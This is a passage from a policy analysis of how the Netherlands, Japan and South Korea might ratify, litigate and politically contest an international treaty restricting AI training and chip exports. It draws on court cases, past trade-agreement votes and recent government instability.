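Articles 93 and 94 give treaties unusual force in Dutch courts. If a provision is precise enough to be "binding on everyone", judges can apply it directly once the government has published it, and must set aside any Dutch law that conflicts with it, including the Constitution. Van Dijk and Tahzib quote a remark that Dutch negotiators sometimes find this a burden, because they have to expect people to rely on the text in court. A ban on training AI systems above a stated number of operations might be precise enough to apply directly, but a duty to set up a national agency would not be.

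Supporters of an AI treaty, not just its opponents, could use this route. In February 2024 the Court of Appeal in The Hague ordered the state to stop exporting parts for F-35 fighter jets to Israel. Three aid and human rights organisations had brought the case, relying partly on the Arms Trade Treaty. The Supreme Court ruled in October 2025 that the decision belonged to the minister, but it gave the minister six weeks to reassess the licence and kept the exports barred in the meantime. Campaigners could bring a similar case to make the government refuse ASML an export licence.

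Judges may already test ministerial regulations and individual decisions against the Constitution, because Article 120 exempts only statutes and treaties from this review. The exemption did not cover the 2023 rules on ASML's machines, which were a ministerial regulation.

### The proposal to change Article 120

The Dutch government wants to let courts test statutes against a list of classic constitutional rights. Its *Kamerbrief over contourennota constitutionele toetsing* of February 2025 outlined this plan and a separate proposal for a constitutional court. Support for the new court has since become less certain. In 2026 senators from the liberal party D66 asked why the coalition agreement did not mention it, according to the interior ministry's *Aanbiedingsnota bij antwoorden vragen EK over herziene handreiking constitutionele toetsing*. The plan to amend Article 120 remains under consideration.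 The Council of State supports it but has advised changes, including to the proposed rule on when the state may limit a right (Mr. Online's *Raad van State ziet afschaffing toetsingsverbod wel zitten*, 2026).

Treaties would remain exempt from review under the proposal, but an ordinary statute carrying out a treaty would not. The list of rights includes Article 14, on expropriation, and Article 7, on press freedom. The Dutch government points out that human rights treaties contain no equivalent of Article 7's ban on censorship. If a statute required an engineer to clear a paper with inspectors, the engineer could use that ban against the statute only after the amendment. If the AI treaty itself required the clearance in precise terms, though, Article 94 would put the treaty above Article 7. The drafters of an AI treaty could therefore affect how much Dutch judges could review by how precisely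 they worded it.

The amendment is probably years away. Two successive parliaments have to pass it, with an election in between, the second time by two-thirds of the votes in each house. A similar bill from 2002 passed its first round in 2008 with a bare majority in the Senate, and lapsed in 2018 before completing the second.

### Japan

Article 81 of Japan's Constitution gives the Supreme Court the final say on the constitutionality of "any law, order, regulation or official act", but does not mention treaties. *Treaties and the Constitution* (Sato, 1968) records that the government has always maintained that courts may review treaties. Courts also review local regulations, which Article 81 does not mention either.

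The leading case began with a protest at an American air base in Sunagawa, west of Tokyo. Prosecutors charged seven people with entering the base, a crime under a law that implemented an agreement with the United States. In March 1959 the Tokyo District Court held that the presence of American troops violated Article 9, which renounces war and forbids Japan to maintain "war potential". Prosecutors appealed directly to the Supreme Court, which reversed the decision that December.

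The Supreme Court of Japan held in *Judgment upon case of the so-called "SUNAKAWA CASE"* that foreign troops Japan did not command were not Japan's war potential. It added that the security treaty was highly political and bore on the country's existence, and that courts could not review such a treaty "unless the said treaty is obviously unconstitutional and void". The court left the question to the Cabinet, the Diet and ultimately the voters, and applied the same limit to government actions that stem from the treaty.

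Whether an AI treaty would get this protection is debatable. The government could say that preventing superintelligence concerns Japan's existence at least as much as American bases do. Tokyo Electron could answer that a limit on selling etching machines is economic regulation. Sato reads the judgment as allowing normal review of treaties that are less political. Even under normal review, a challenger would be unlikely to win, because the Supreme Court has rejected nearly all constitutional challenges.

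The Sunagawa judgment also dealt with how the state had approved the agreement on American forces, which the Cabinet signed in 1952 without asking the Diet for separate approval. The Supreme Court of Japan held that the Diet's approval of the security treaty already covered the agreement, and noted that each house had voted down a resolution demanding separate approval. If a Diet majority accepted the Cabinet's decision to conclude a chip agreement on its own, the courts would very likely accept it too. The judgment gives less guidance on a case where one house demanded a vote and the Cabinet refused.

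The judgment remains the leading precedent, although American diplomatic telegrams have since damaged its reputation. The Japan Times reported that the US ambassador urged Japan's foreign minister to take the case straight to the Supreme Court, and that Chief Justice Kotaro Tanaka privately told the ambassador the case would get priority.

Japanese courts also decide only concrete disputes. In 1952 the Supreme Court refused to hear an opposition politician's general challenge to the National Police Reserve, the forerunner of today's armed forces. More than a thousand people sued in 2015 to stop Japan from joining the Trans-Pacific Partnership, and the Tokyo District Court dismissed their case two years later. An opponent of an AI treaty would probably have to wait to sue until officials applied it to someone.

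### South Korea

South Korea has a separate Constitutional Court with nine justices. Anyone whose basic rights the state has infringed may bring a constitutional complaint, which needs the votes of six justices to succeed. State organs may also bring a competence dispute, in which the Court decides by simple majority which of them holds a power.

The Court can review what a treaty says. In 2001 it accepted that a treaty is an exercise of state power and heard fishermen's complaints against a fisheries agreement with Japan, but it rejected them. In 2013 it dismissed a citizen's complaint that the free trade agreement with the United States had in effect amended the Constitution without the required referendum, reasoning that a treaty ranks below the Constitution and so cannot amend it. Yun (2025) writes in *Dualist Dilemma in International Human Rights Law at the Korean Constitutional Court*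 that most Korean constitutional scholars give a treaty approved by the Assembly the same force as a statute. On that basis, the Court could strike down a clause of an AI treaty, as it does with statutes, but it has never done this to a treaty.

Legislators have had little success challenging how the government approves treaties. In 2007 the Court dismissed a case from opposition members who said the government should have submitted side agreements on rice imports to the Assembly. The Court held that only the Assembly as a whole could defend its right of consent, and that nothing the president did could infringe an individual member's right to vote. It dismissed a similar case over the American trade agreement later that year. The Assembly would need a majority to bring a case, so an opposition party could sue over a bypassed vote only if it controlled the Assembly.

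Members have had slightly more success in cases against their own colleagues. In December 2008 the chair of the foreign affairs committee locked opposition members out of the room while the committee took up the trade agreement with the United States. The Court ruled two years later that this had violated their right to deliberate, but refused to annul the committee's action.

A private company might succeed in challenging a treaty where legislators failed. Article 6(1) of the Constitution gives domestic force only to treaties "duly concluded and promulgated", and according to Yun, the kinds of treaty listed in Article 60(1) need the Assembly's consent to have that force. If the government skipped a required vote and then fined a chip firm under the treaty, the firm could argue that the treaty was not Korean law.

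That argument would not work against a non-binding arrangement. In December 2015 the foreign ministers of South Korea and Japan announced a settlement over the "comfort women", whom the Japanese military had forced into sexual slavery before and during the Second World War. Survivors and relatives complained that the settlement violated their rights. The Court dismissed the complaint in December 2019. It held that the announcement was a political agreement that created no legal rights or duties and so could not infringe anyone's rights. It noted that the ministers had announced the deal orally and that the government had not sought the Assembly's consent.

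The 2019 reasoning makes it harder for judges to police the line between treaties and memorandums, because a government can avoid both the Assembly's vote and the Court's review by choosing a non-binding form. South Korea's $350 billion investment memorandum is a harder case than the 2015 announcement because it is a signed text involving large sums.

### If a chip firm sued over its property

Suppose the treaty has passed, inspectors want to enter a firm's chip plant, and a ministry has refused licences for some of the firm's exports. The firm says both measures violate its property rights. It could bring the following cases.

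| State | What the firm could challenge | Time limit | Would ratification wait? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | The licence decision; the implementing law, in a civil suit based on the European Convention on Human Rights | Six weeks to object to a licence decision | No |
| Japan | The licence decision or an inspection order; the firm could also claim compensation | Six months after learning of the decision | No |
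| South Korea | The licence decision, in an ordinary court; the implementing law, in a constitutional complaint | 90 days after learning of the decision or of the infringement | Only if the Constitutional Court suspended the law first, or the government chose to wait |

The claim against inspections looks weak. Japan's Supreme Court held in 1972 that tax officials could inspect business records without a judge's warrant, and all three countries already admit international inspectors to chemical plants. The firm would have more grounds to challenge the loss of a licence, especially one the government had already granted. In 1989 the European Court of Human Rights treated the withdrawal of a Swedish restaurant's alcohol licence as an interference with property, though it found the interference lawful.

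In 1969 the Tokyo District Court held that the Japanese government had acted unlawfully in refusing exhibitors export licences for certain goods they wanted to take to a trade fair in China. The government had refused because of COCOM, an informal Western arrangement for restricting exports to communist countries. The statute at the time allowed export limits only for economic reasons, and an informal arrangement could not add a political one. The exhibitors still received no damages, and the fair was over. Japan's law now covers security, so a refusal based on a chip treaty would be easier to defend, but a court could still find that officials had exceeded their powers under the statute.

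Dutch fur farmers went further and challenged a statute. Parliament had banned mink farming from 2024, and in 2014 a court in The Hague suspended the ban because the farmers would get too little compensation. An appeal court restored the ban in 2015, and the Supreme Court upheld that decision in 2016. Discussing the case, the Dutch government notes that Dutch judges may not set aside a statute by reading the European Convention on Human Rights more generously than the European Court of Human Rights does. ASML could hope for a similar suspension, but it would probably lose eventually if the law gave it time to adjust and some compensation.

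The nearest Korean case concerns the Kaesong industrial complex in North Korea, which Seoul shut in February 2016 after a nuclear test and a rocket launch. Companies that had invested there complained that the closure violated their property rights. The Constitutional Court agreed to review the decision despite its political nature, but rejected the complaint in January 2022. It held that the losses were not an expropriation requiring compensation under the Constitution. To challenge a production cap on the same grounds, SK hynix would have to explain why the cap was different from the Kaesong closure.

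A firm that won in court would still not undo the ratification. Sato explains that a Japanese ruling against a treaty takes effect only in domestic law, so Japan stays bound internationally and the government has to do its best to fix the defect. The same is true of the Netherlands and South Korea. International law makes a narrow exception for a state that broke its own rules on treaty-making, but it would not apply here, because violating a firm's property rights does not breach those rules. The state would have to change its law, pay the firm, withdraw from the treaty or remain in breach.

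A court can veto the treaty only before ratification, and this could most plausibly happen in South Korea. A firm can file a constitutional complaint against a Korean statute before it takes effect if the harm is already certain, and the Constitutional Court can suspend the statute while it considers the case, though it seldom does. The president could still ratify the treaty during a suspension, but South Korea would have no law for carrying it out. If the treaty needed South Korea's ratification to take effect and the president decided to wait for the ruling, which took almost six years in the Kaesong case, every other party would have to wait as well.

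## What past trade-treaty fights show

Parliaments in the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea have never voted on a treaty that restricts their own chip firms. All three have fought bitterly over trade agreements, which also require particular industries to give something up to keep a promise to other governments. Four such agreements were eventually approved, between ten months and almost six years after signature.

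### CETA and the missing Senate majority

CETA, the trade agreement between the EU and Canada, removes almost all tariffs between them. It also provides for an investment court, where a Canadian investor could claim damages from a European government without going to national courts. The EU, its member states and Canada signed CETA on 30 October 2016. Most of it has applied provisionally since September 2017, but the investment court cannot start until every member state has ratified the agreement.

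The Dutch House of Representatives approved CETA on 18 February 2020 by 72 votes to 69. The Eerste Kamer's *Overzicht van stemmingen in de Tweede Kamer* (2020) shows that the yes votes came from the four coalition parties and one independent. The no votes came from across the political spectrum, including the far-right PVV, the green party GroenLinks, the Socialists, Labour and the Calvinist SGP. AP reported that opponents feared Canadian farmers, with lower costs and looser animal-welfare rules, would undercut Dutch ones, and that multinationals would bring claims against the state. Labour had helped negotiate CETA while in government but turned against it in opposition.

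The House also passed several motions, which do not legally bind the government. One asked for measures to offset any disproportionate harm from CETA, and another asked for a fund to help farmers switch to circular agriculture.

Two members, Van Weerdenburg of the PVV and Bisschop of the SGP, proposed an amendment to require a two-thirds majority for CETA under Article 91(3) of the Constitution. They objected to CETA's joint committees, where Canadian and EU representatives can take decisions that bind the member states without further ratification. In their view, this departed from Article 81, under which the government and parliament make laws together. The House rejected the amendment. Opponents of an AI treaty would have a stronger version of the same argument, since the MIRI draft's Executive Council could amend the treaty itself.

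The coalition was six votes short of a Senate majority, according to Pig Business' *Tweede Kamer stemt in met CETA*. The bill stayed in the Senate for more than two years while senators put hundreds of questions to the government. On 11 July 2022, opponents Faber-Van de Klashorst, Otten and colleagues revived the two-thirds argument in *Motie van het lid Faber-Van de Klashorst c.s.*, which asked the Senate to declare that it could approve CETA only if two-thirds of its members agreed.

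The Senate rejected the motion the next day, just before it voted on the treaty. The Eerste Kamer's *Stemming motie Goedkeuring twee overeenkomsten tussen Canada en de Europese Unie* (2022) lists the parties on each side but gives no count, because senators voted by standing up. GroenLinks had supported the amendment in the lower house and still opposed CETA, but its senators voted against the motion because they considered the Council of State's advice on the constitutional question decisive. The Socialists backed the motion as a political signal and cited twenty legal scholars who disagreed with the Council.

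CETA then passed by 40 votes to 35. Under the stricter two-thirds rule, it would have needed 50 of the 75 votes and fallen ten short.

Labour's six senators decided the result. If they had voted no, CETA would have lost by 34 to 41. According to the Eerste Kamer's *Stemming Goedkeuring Brede Economische en Handelsovereenkomst tussen Canada en de Europese Unie* (2022), their spokesman, Ruud Koole, conceded that CETA was not ideal but thought it would strengthen Europe in an unstable world. He also welcomed a new complaints mechanism for trade unions and campaign groups. Russia had invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and Carleton University names the invasion as a reason for Labour's change of position.

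Karimi, a GroenLinks senator, had dismissed that mechanism the day before because it changed nothing in the treaty (the Eerste Kamer's *Goedkeuring twee overeenkomsten tussen Canada en de Europese Unie* records the debate). The war and the concession together seem to have let Labour return to an agreement it had once supported, but GroenLinks, which rejected CETA's whole purpose, still voted no despite both.

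Dutch farmers were more divided over CETA than the debate implied. DutchNews.nl's *Senate backs CETA trade deal after Labour drops opposition* describes the agriculture lobby as an opponent. But Karimi quoted a letter from LTO Nederland, a large farmers' organisation, urging senators to approve CETA because exports to Canada were growing faster than imports. The letter is better evidence of LTO's position than the article, though other farmers clearly disagreed with LTO.

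The objections were to CETA's terms, not to Canada. On the same day, the Senate approved a separate treaty on political cooperation with Canada, and only the PVV and another far-right party, Forum for Democracy, voted against it (Eerste Kamer, *Stemming Goedkeuring Strategische partnerschapsovereenkomst tussen de Europese Unie en Canada*, 2022).

Senators settled for a promise from the trade minister (2022), made during the debate, to tell both chambers in advance about certain joint committee decisions. They voted down a motion that would have sent every change in investment protection back to parliament. Japan's government had made a similar promise in 1973, when it agreed to report changes to its uranium ceiling.

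More than five years of delay did little harm to trade because exporters already had their tariff cuts. An AI treaty's production caps and inspections probably could not start before ratification, so a similar delay would leave its main provisions unused.

### The Ukraine referendum

The EU's association agreement with Ukraine, which combines free trade with political cooperation, passed the Dutch lower house in April 2015 and the Senate in July with little difficulty. A law that took effect that month let citizens demand an advisory referendum on recently passed legislation, and campaigners collected the 300,000 signatures they needed.

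On 6 April 2016, Dutch voters rejected the act approving the EU-Ukraine Association Agreement by 2,509,395 votes to 1,571,874, according to the Kiesraad's *Proces-verbaal uitslag van referendum* (2016). Turnout was 32.28 percent, just above the 30 percent the law required. The government had to reconsider the act but did not have to follow the result.

Prime Minister Mark Rutte took the voters' objections to the other EU leaders and came back with a binding interpretation of the agreement, which the European Council (2016) published on 15 December. It confirmed that the agreement did not make Ukraine a candidate for EU membership, oblige anyone to defend the country, give Ukrainians a right to live and work in the EU, or require member states to pay more aid. The leaders left the text of the agreement unchanged, and their decision would lapse if the Netherlands failed to ratify.

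The Dutch lower house approved a new bill on the association agreement with Ukraine on 23 February 2017, by 89 votes to 55 (Eerste Kamer, 2017). The Christian Democrats, ChristenUnie and the SGP, which had all supported the agreement in 2015, voted against it three weeks before a general election. On 30 May, after the election, the ChristenUnie and SGP senators voted in favour, as did nine of the twelve Christian Democrats. Knapen, who spoke for the Christian Democrats, said the majority attached importance to international stability while the minority felt bound by the referendum (Eerste Kamer, *Stemming Associatieovereenkomst met Oekraïne*, 2017). The agreement took full effect that September.

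Parliament repealed the referendum law in 2018, so opponents of an AI treaty could not call a vote under it. A Dutch government facing a revolt over ASML could still use Rutte's solution and ask for a binding statement that, for example, the treaty did not cover research on existing machines. But under the MIRI draft it would need the agreement of the United States and China, whereas Rutte needed the agreement of 27 European partners who badly wanted the Dutch to ratify.

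### Rice, beef and the Trans-Pacific Partnership

The Trans-Pacific Partnership (TPP) would have cut tariffs among twelve countries, including Japan and the United States. Japanese farmers had the most to lose, and JA, the national network of farm cooperatives, had campaigned against it for years. In 2013 the agriculture committees of both houses of Japan's parliament passed resolutions demanding protection for five groups of products: rice, wheat, beef and pork, dairy, and sugar.

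The government negotiated exceptions for these products and then spent heavily on what the exceptions did not cover. In January 2016, before Japan signed the agreement, the Diet approved about 312 billion yen for farm measures in a supplementary budget. The government also promised to buy domestic rice for its reserves to match extra imports, and to raise its coverage of beef and pork farmers' losses from 80 to 90 percent. The bill accompanying the treaty wrote the livestock scheme into law.

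Japan signed the agreement on 4 February 2016, and the government sent it and the bill to the Diet in March. The opposition Democratic Party (民進党, 2017) says the government handed over negotiating papers that were entirely blacked out. After a public outcry, the government gave up on passing the agreement that session.

Debate resumed in October and quickly turned to whether the farm safeguards would work. The promise on rice was based on the assumption that imported and domestic rice sold at the same price, but it emerged that traders had been disguising the true price of imports. Then the agriculture minister, Yamamoto, suggested at a party that the government might force a vote, which gave the opposition another grievance.

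Donald Trump, who had promised to leave the TPP, won the American election on 8 November. Japan's lower house approved the treaty two days later, and DW's *Japan approves TPP trade pact* (2016) reported that the move was widely seen as an empty gesture. The upper house approved it on 9 December by 165 votes to 70, according to MIC's *Japan ratifies TPP despite growing setbacks*. Nobuteru Ishihara, the minister responsible, told diplomats from the other signatories that the two houses had debated it for more than 130 hours.

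Prime Minister Shinzo Abe's party had an ample majority in both houses, so he did not need opposition votes to ratify the TPP. Kurtenbach, writing for AP, reported that many saw the agreement as a way for Abe to push through difficult farm reforms. Ministers also made a security case. The deputy foreign minister, Kentaro Sonoura, described the TPP as a bond among countries that shared freedom, democracy and the rule of law, and as a contribution to peace in the region. The main opposition party still opposed the agreement, and the government would have won without the security argument.

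The United States withdrew from the Trans-Pacific Partnership (TPP) in January 2017, which ended the original agreement. If any signatory failed to ratify within two years, the TPP could take effect only if it was ratified by at least six countries that together produced 85 percent of the group's economic output. That figure could not be reached without both the United States and Japan, so in effect both had to ratify.

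The remaining eleven countries signed a revised agreement in March 2018 that needed only six ratifications, regardless of the size of the economies. Japan's Diet approved it in June, and it entered into force that December. In the upper house, Hiroe Makiyama spoke against it for the opposition, attacking the government's scandals at length before she turned to trade.

### South Korea's agreement with the United States

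South Korean President Roh Moo-hyun's government signed a free trade agreement with the United States on 30 June 2007. Korean carmakers and electronics firms expected to export more, while farmers and small shopkeepers expected to lose business. Neither country's legislature approved the agreement for more than four years, and both countries contributed to the delay.

Huge protests broke out in Seoul in 2008 over a separate deal to reopen the South Korean market to American beef. Members of the U.S. Congress had demanded the reopening before they would consider the trade agreement. The National Assembly's foreign affairs committee took up the agreement behind locked doors in December 2008 and approved it in April 2009.

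By then the obstacle was in Washington, where the Obama administration wanted better terms for American carmakers. A renegotiation in December 2010 let the United States keep its 2.5 percent tariff on Korean cars until the agreement's fifth year. In return South Korea could keep a tariff on some American pork for two more years and wait longer to apply new patent rules for medicines. The Korean government had to submit the agreement to the Assembly again in 2011, partly because officials had found nearly 300 errors in the Korean translation.

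The last dispute was over American investors' right to take South Korea to arbitration, which opponents regarded as a surrender of sovereignty. Roh's negotiators had signed the text with the clause in it, but the Democratic Party, which had inherited much of Roh's support, now refused to approve the agreement unless the clause was removed. On 15 November 2011 President Lee Myung-bak went to the Assembly and offered to ask the United States to renegotiate the clause within three months of the agreement taking effect. The opposition wanted a written promise from the Americans first.

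After the U.S. Congress passed the Korea-U.S. free trade agreement in October 2011, President Lee's party stopped waiting and called a plenary session without warning on 22 November. An opposition member set off a tear-gas canister in front of the Speaker's chair. The Assembly then approved the treaty by 151 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions, and passed 14 related bills the same day. Most opposition members did not vote. A few weeks later, the Assembly's foreign affairs committee called for the arbitration clause to be renegotiated, according to VOA, but the agreement entered into force in March 2012 with the clause unchanged.

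In 2011 the government raised its support plan for farming and fishing to about 22 trillion won over ten years (roughly $20 billion at the time). The opposition had said it would renegotiate or scrap the agreement if it came to power, but it lost the parliamentary election in April 2012.

### What ended the opposition

| Agreement | Signature to final vote | Main objections | What opponents or losers got | What decided the vote |
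|---|---|---|---|---|
| CETA, Netherlands | 5 years 8 months | Investment court, farm competition, food standards | Complaints mechanism; notice of some committee decisions | Six Labour senators changed position |
| Ukraine agreement, Netherlands | 2 years 11 months | EU membership, defence duties, migration | Binding interpretation by EU leaders | Most Christian Democrat senators voted yes |
| TPP, Japan | 10 months | Farm imports, secrecy | Exceptions for farm products; subsidies | Government majority in both houses |
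| Korea–US agreement | 4 years 5 months | Arbitration, farming, small shops | Farm support; offer to reopen the arbitration clause | Government majority |

Abe and Lee paid the farmers, listened to objections and then outvoted their opponents. The Dutch government lacked a majority in the Senate and had to win votes from other parties. Its concessions were small and mostly procedural or interpretive, and none changed a treaty's text.

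Security arguments seem to have changed votes only in the Netherlands, where a few senators could decide the outcome. Labour's change on CETA followed a war in Europe, and the Christian Democrats who voted for the Ukraine agreement were thinking of stability on the EU's border. In South Korea, the American alliance was an obvious argument for the trade agreement, but it did not persuade the Democratic Party.

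Parties also tended to support agreements in government and oppose them in opposition. Dutch Labour and the Korean Democrats each opposed a text that they or their predecessors had negotiated. In Japan, governments of the Democratic Party of Japan moved towards joining the TPP talks in 2010 and 2011, while Abe's Liberal Democrats campaigned against joining on terms that exempted no products. By 2016 the two sides had swapped positions. An AI treaty that took several years to negotiate could easily lose its original supporters in the same way, though a change of government can also lead former critics to promote a treaty.

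### How unusual these fights were

Most treaties don't meet this kind of resistance. Morijn and van Vugt found no Dutch refusals, and an average approval time of about 200 days, in a period that includes both CETA and the Ukraine agreement. In Japan, the Democratic Party, then the main opposition, supported 16 of the 20 treaties that the Diet approved in its 2017 ordinary session, according to the party's own summary of its votes. In South Korea, Na found that most treaties never reach the Assembly.

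The four agreements that Japan's Democrats opposed in 2017 are closer to an AI treaty than farm tariffs are. Three let Japan's forces share supplies with those of the United States, Australia and Britain, and the fourth covered nuclear cooperation with India. Japan's political parties disagreed despite the agreements' security purpose, but the Diet approved all four.

International comparisons offer little evidence on the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. *International Treaty Ratification Votes Database (ITRVD)* (Ostermann, Böller and colleagues, 2022) covers 6,010 votes on treaties in the parliaments of ten countries, but these three are not among them.

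Approval rates also overstate how easily treaties pass, because governments try not to submit ones they expect to lose. Parliaments do sometimes reject treaties. In July 2012 the European Parliament voted down the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement (ACTA) by 478 votes to 39, after protesters across Europe objected that its anti-piracy rules would restrict the internet. Japan later ratified ACTA, but the agreement never took effect because it fell short of the six ratifications it needed. ACTA's opponents were mostly internet users with no industry to protect, and an AI treaty that limited which models people could train or use might draw protests from many of the same people.

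### Where the comparison with an AI treaty breaks down

Exporters typically support trade treaties, while farmers oppose them. An AI treaty would hurt leading exporters. Samsung could expect to gain from the Korea–US trade agreement, but a cap on memory chips would cut into one of its best businesses. ASML would face limits on both sales and research. The public would gain from a lower risk of disaster, but that benefit would be spread across the whole world, so no single industry would have much reason to campaign for the treaty.

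Japanese and Korean governments paid farmers before asking parliament to vote because farmers have many votes in many constituencies. Chip firms employ fewer people in fewer places. Their influence comes more from tax revenue, exports and the government's hopes for growth, so a cabinet might hesitate to sign an AI treaty at all. In three of the four trade cases, the cabinet that signed the agreement was committed to it. In the fourth, South Korea, the succeeding cabinet was also committed.

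Chip firms would also be harder to compensate than farmers. A ministry can estimate what a beef farmer loses when prices fall and pay nine-tenths of it, but nobody can say with much confidence what SK hynix would have earned from memory it was not allowed to make, or what a banned line of research at ASML would have been worth after ten years. The sums would almost certainly be far larger than the farm packages, and voters might resent paying them to some of the richest companies in the country.

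The sovereignty objections apply much better to an AI treaty. Dutch and Korean opponents fought hardest over foreign tribunals and joint committees, which could award damages or adjust rules. The MIRI draft would let foreign inspectors stop a production line. Leaving it would also be harder. A party can withdraw from CETA, the revised TPP or the Korea–US agreement on about six months' notice, without giving up any equipment, so a hesitant legislator could vote yes knowing that a later government could leave.

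Supporters of an AI treaty would start with a stronger security argument than any trade minister had, since the treaty's whole purpose would be to prevent a catastrophe. But they could not argue, as Koole and Sonoura both did for a trade agreement, that it would build closer ties with friendly democracies, because an AI treaty on the MIRI model would give China a veto over what Dutch and Korean firms could sell.

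## Unstable governments and lost parliamentary time

On 3 June 2025, the Dutch cabinet collapsed and South Koreans elected a president to replace the one the Constitutional Court had removed for declaring martial law. Japan's prime minister was governing without a majority in the lower house. If an AI treaty had reached the three parliaments that week, none of the governments could have been sure of getting it through, even if most legislators had liked the text.

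Ratification capacity means a government able to present a treaty, a majority able to pass it and enough time to do so. If any of these is missing, a treaty can fail even if nobody votes against it.

### How a treaty runs out of time

When a Dutch cabinet falls, the ministers offer their resignations to the king, who asks them to stay on and do whatever the Kingdom's interest requires until a new cabinet takes office. No statute lists what a caretaker cabinet may do. Ministers keep their legal powers, including the power to sign treaties and issue regulations, but by convention they avoid starting contentious new policy. Each chamber can also vote, by simple majority, to declare pending items controversial, which postpones them until there is a new cabinet.

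Dutch bills survive the fall of a cabinet and an election, so a bill approving an AI treaty would wait in whichever chamber it had reached, as the bill on the migration-policy centre did after 2021. Tacit approval might be harder to suspend because statute fixes the thirty-day period. Members who wanted to shelve a treaty submitted for tacit approval would probably have to demand a vote on it first.

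Japan's rule is harsher. Under Article 68 of the Diet Act, unfinished business lapses when a session ends unless the house dealing with it votes to let a committee keep considering it. If the prime minister dissolves the lower house, in practice all pending business lapses, and the government has to start again in the new Diet.

A bill to cut the number of lower-house seats has run into nearly all of these problems. The ruling Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) and its partner, the Japan Innovation Party, introduced it in late 2025. The Diet did not debate it before the session closed on 17 December and carried it over to January (Jiji Press, *Extra Diet Session Closes in Japan*, 2025). Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi then dissolved the lower house, and the bill lapsed. Opposition resistance stalled another attempt in July 2026 (Central News Agency, Taiwan, *日本國會休會 高市早苗政府所提法案全數通過*, 2026). The lower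 house passed a version on 1 December, eleven days before the session was due to end. The coalition was considering an extension because it lacks a majority in the upper house (Jiji Press, *Lower House Passes Seat Cut Bill as Extension Eyed for Current Session*, 2026).

The thirty-day rule would improve a treaty's chances, but only if the thirty days fall within the session. News On Japan's *Tax Relief and Electoral Reform in Focus at Next Extraordinary Diet Session* reports that the autumn 2026 session was planned for 69 days, from 5 October to 12 December. Without an extension, the lower house would have had to approve a treaty by about 12 November for the rule to apply. An implementing bill, which the upper house can hold for sixty days, would have had to pass the lower house within about a week of the session opening.

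A policy can still become law after a bill proposing it lapses. In June 2025 an upper-house committee did not vote on an opposition bill to abolish a petrol surcharge, and Asia News Network's *No vote in Japan's Upper House on bill* (2025) reported that the bill was likely to be scrapped. By December the Diet had passed legislation abolishing the surcharge.

South Korea gives legislators the most time. Article 51 of its Constitution allows unfinished business to carry over from one session to the next until the Assembly's four-year term expires. The government submitted its trade agreement with the United States in September 2007, but it lapsed when the Assembly's term ended in May 2008, and the government had to submit it again that October.

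### Governments that fell, 2023 to 2025

Mark Rutte's fourth cabinet fell on 7 July 2023 in a dispute over asylum, mainly over refugees' right to bring their families. The far-right PVV won the election on 22 November, and four parties needed more than seven months of talks to form a cabinet under Dick Schoof. That cabinet took office on 2 July 2024 and fell on 3 June 2025, when the PVV left, again over asylum. In August a second party, NSC, left the caretaker cabinet because its partners would not agree to further measures against Israel. The two remaining parties had about a fifth of the seats in the lower house. After an election on 29 October, Rob Jetten of the liberal party D66 formed the current cabinet, which took office on 23 February 2026.

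Caretakers ran the Netherlands for 626 of the 962 days between Rutte's fall and Jetten's arrival, almost two-thirds. Schoof's cabinet had full powers for the other 336 days, which was long enough for express approval of an uncontroversial treaty but less than half the average time for the three most recent treaties on which members forced a vote.

In February 2024 Japan's coalition of the LDP and Komeito held majorities in both houses, with 291 of the 465 seats in the lower house and 143 of the 248 in the upper house, according to a Cabinet Office table of Diet members (2024). It lost its lower-house majority on 27 October 2024, in an election that Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba had called within days of taking office. The Japan Times (2025) reported that the next session opened with doubts about whether the budget would pass before the new fiscal year. On 20 July 2025 the coalition lost its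 upper-house majority too. Ishiba announced his resignation in September, Komeito left the coalition in October, and Takaichi became prime minister on 21 October with the Japan Innovation Party as her new partner.

In South Korea, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on 3 December 2024, after months of conflict with the opposition-controlled National Assembly. Legislators voted within hours to end it. They impeached Yoon on 14 December, which suspended him from office, and the Constitutional Court removed him on 4 April 2025. Three officials served as acting president before Lee Jae Myung took office on 4 June. The Assembly impeached the first of them, Prime Minister Han Duck-soo, after less than two weeks in the role, though the Court later reinstated him.

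South Korea had no elected president in charge for 172 days. Throughout that time it had a working Assembly with a clear majority, but it lacked a government that could make commitments abroad. In April 2025 Korean ministers opened tariff talks in Washington and aimed for a deal in July, which left the decision to whoever won the election. Lee's government reached the agreement on 30 July.

### Who could pass a treaty in December 2026

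The table shows the position in early December 2026. The Dutch Senate figure comes from the 2023 election and the Korean figure from June 2026, so later defections or by-elections may have changed either figure slightly.

| State | Government | Lower or only chamber | Upper chamber | Next scheduled elections | Could it pass a treaty alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Jetten: D66, VVD, CDA | 66 of 150 | 21 of 75 | Senate, spring 2027; lower house, by 2030 | No |
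| Japan | Takaichi: LDP, Japan Innovation Party | 352 of 465 (elected in February 2026) | About 120 of 248 | Half the upper house, summer 2028; lower house, by February 2030 | Yes |
| South Korea | Lee: Democratic Party | 161 of 300 | None | Assembly, April 2028; president, 2030 | Yes, unless the treaty stalls in committee |

Jetten's cabinet is the weakest of the three. If every member voted, it would need ten more votes in the lower house and seventeen more in the Senate. PRO, the party formed by the merger of GroenLinks and Labour, could supply the ten lower-house votes. But the two parties won only 14 Senate seats in 2023, so even with their support the coalition would be three votes short there. They also voted on opposite sides when the Senate approved CETA in 2022, so their senators might not agree on an AI treaty either.

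The cabinet cannot even rely on its own parties. On 12 November 2026, members of the liberal VVD voted against the cabinet's tax plan because D66 and the Christian Democrat CDA had agreed changes to it with PRO. The plan passed with 76 of 150 seats. The VVD's leader, Dilan Yesilgöz, called the minority cabinet a "failed experiment" (Gore-Langton, *Jetten cabinet survives crisis as coalition agrees to carry on*, 2026). After four days of crisis talks, the three parties decided to continue and brought in Sybrand Buma, vice-president of the Council of State, to advise on deals with the opposition. In September, Jetten had refused to say which parties he preferred to work with (The Hague Insider, *No choice, no direction*, 2026).

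A minority cabinet can look for a different majority on each subject, so these numbers do not rule out a treaty, but opposition parties could ask for something in return for their votes. The bargaining might have to start again after the provincial elections of March 2027, because the new provincial councillors choose the next Senate that spring.

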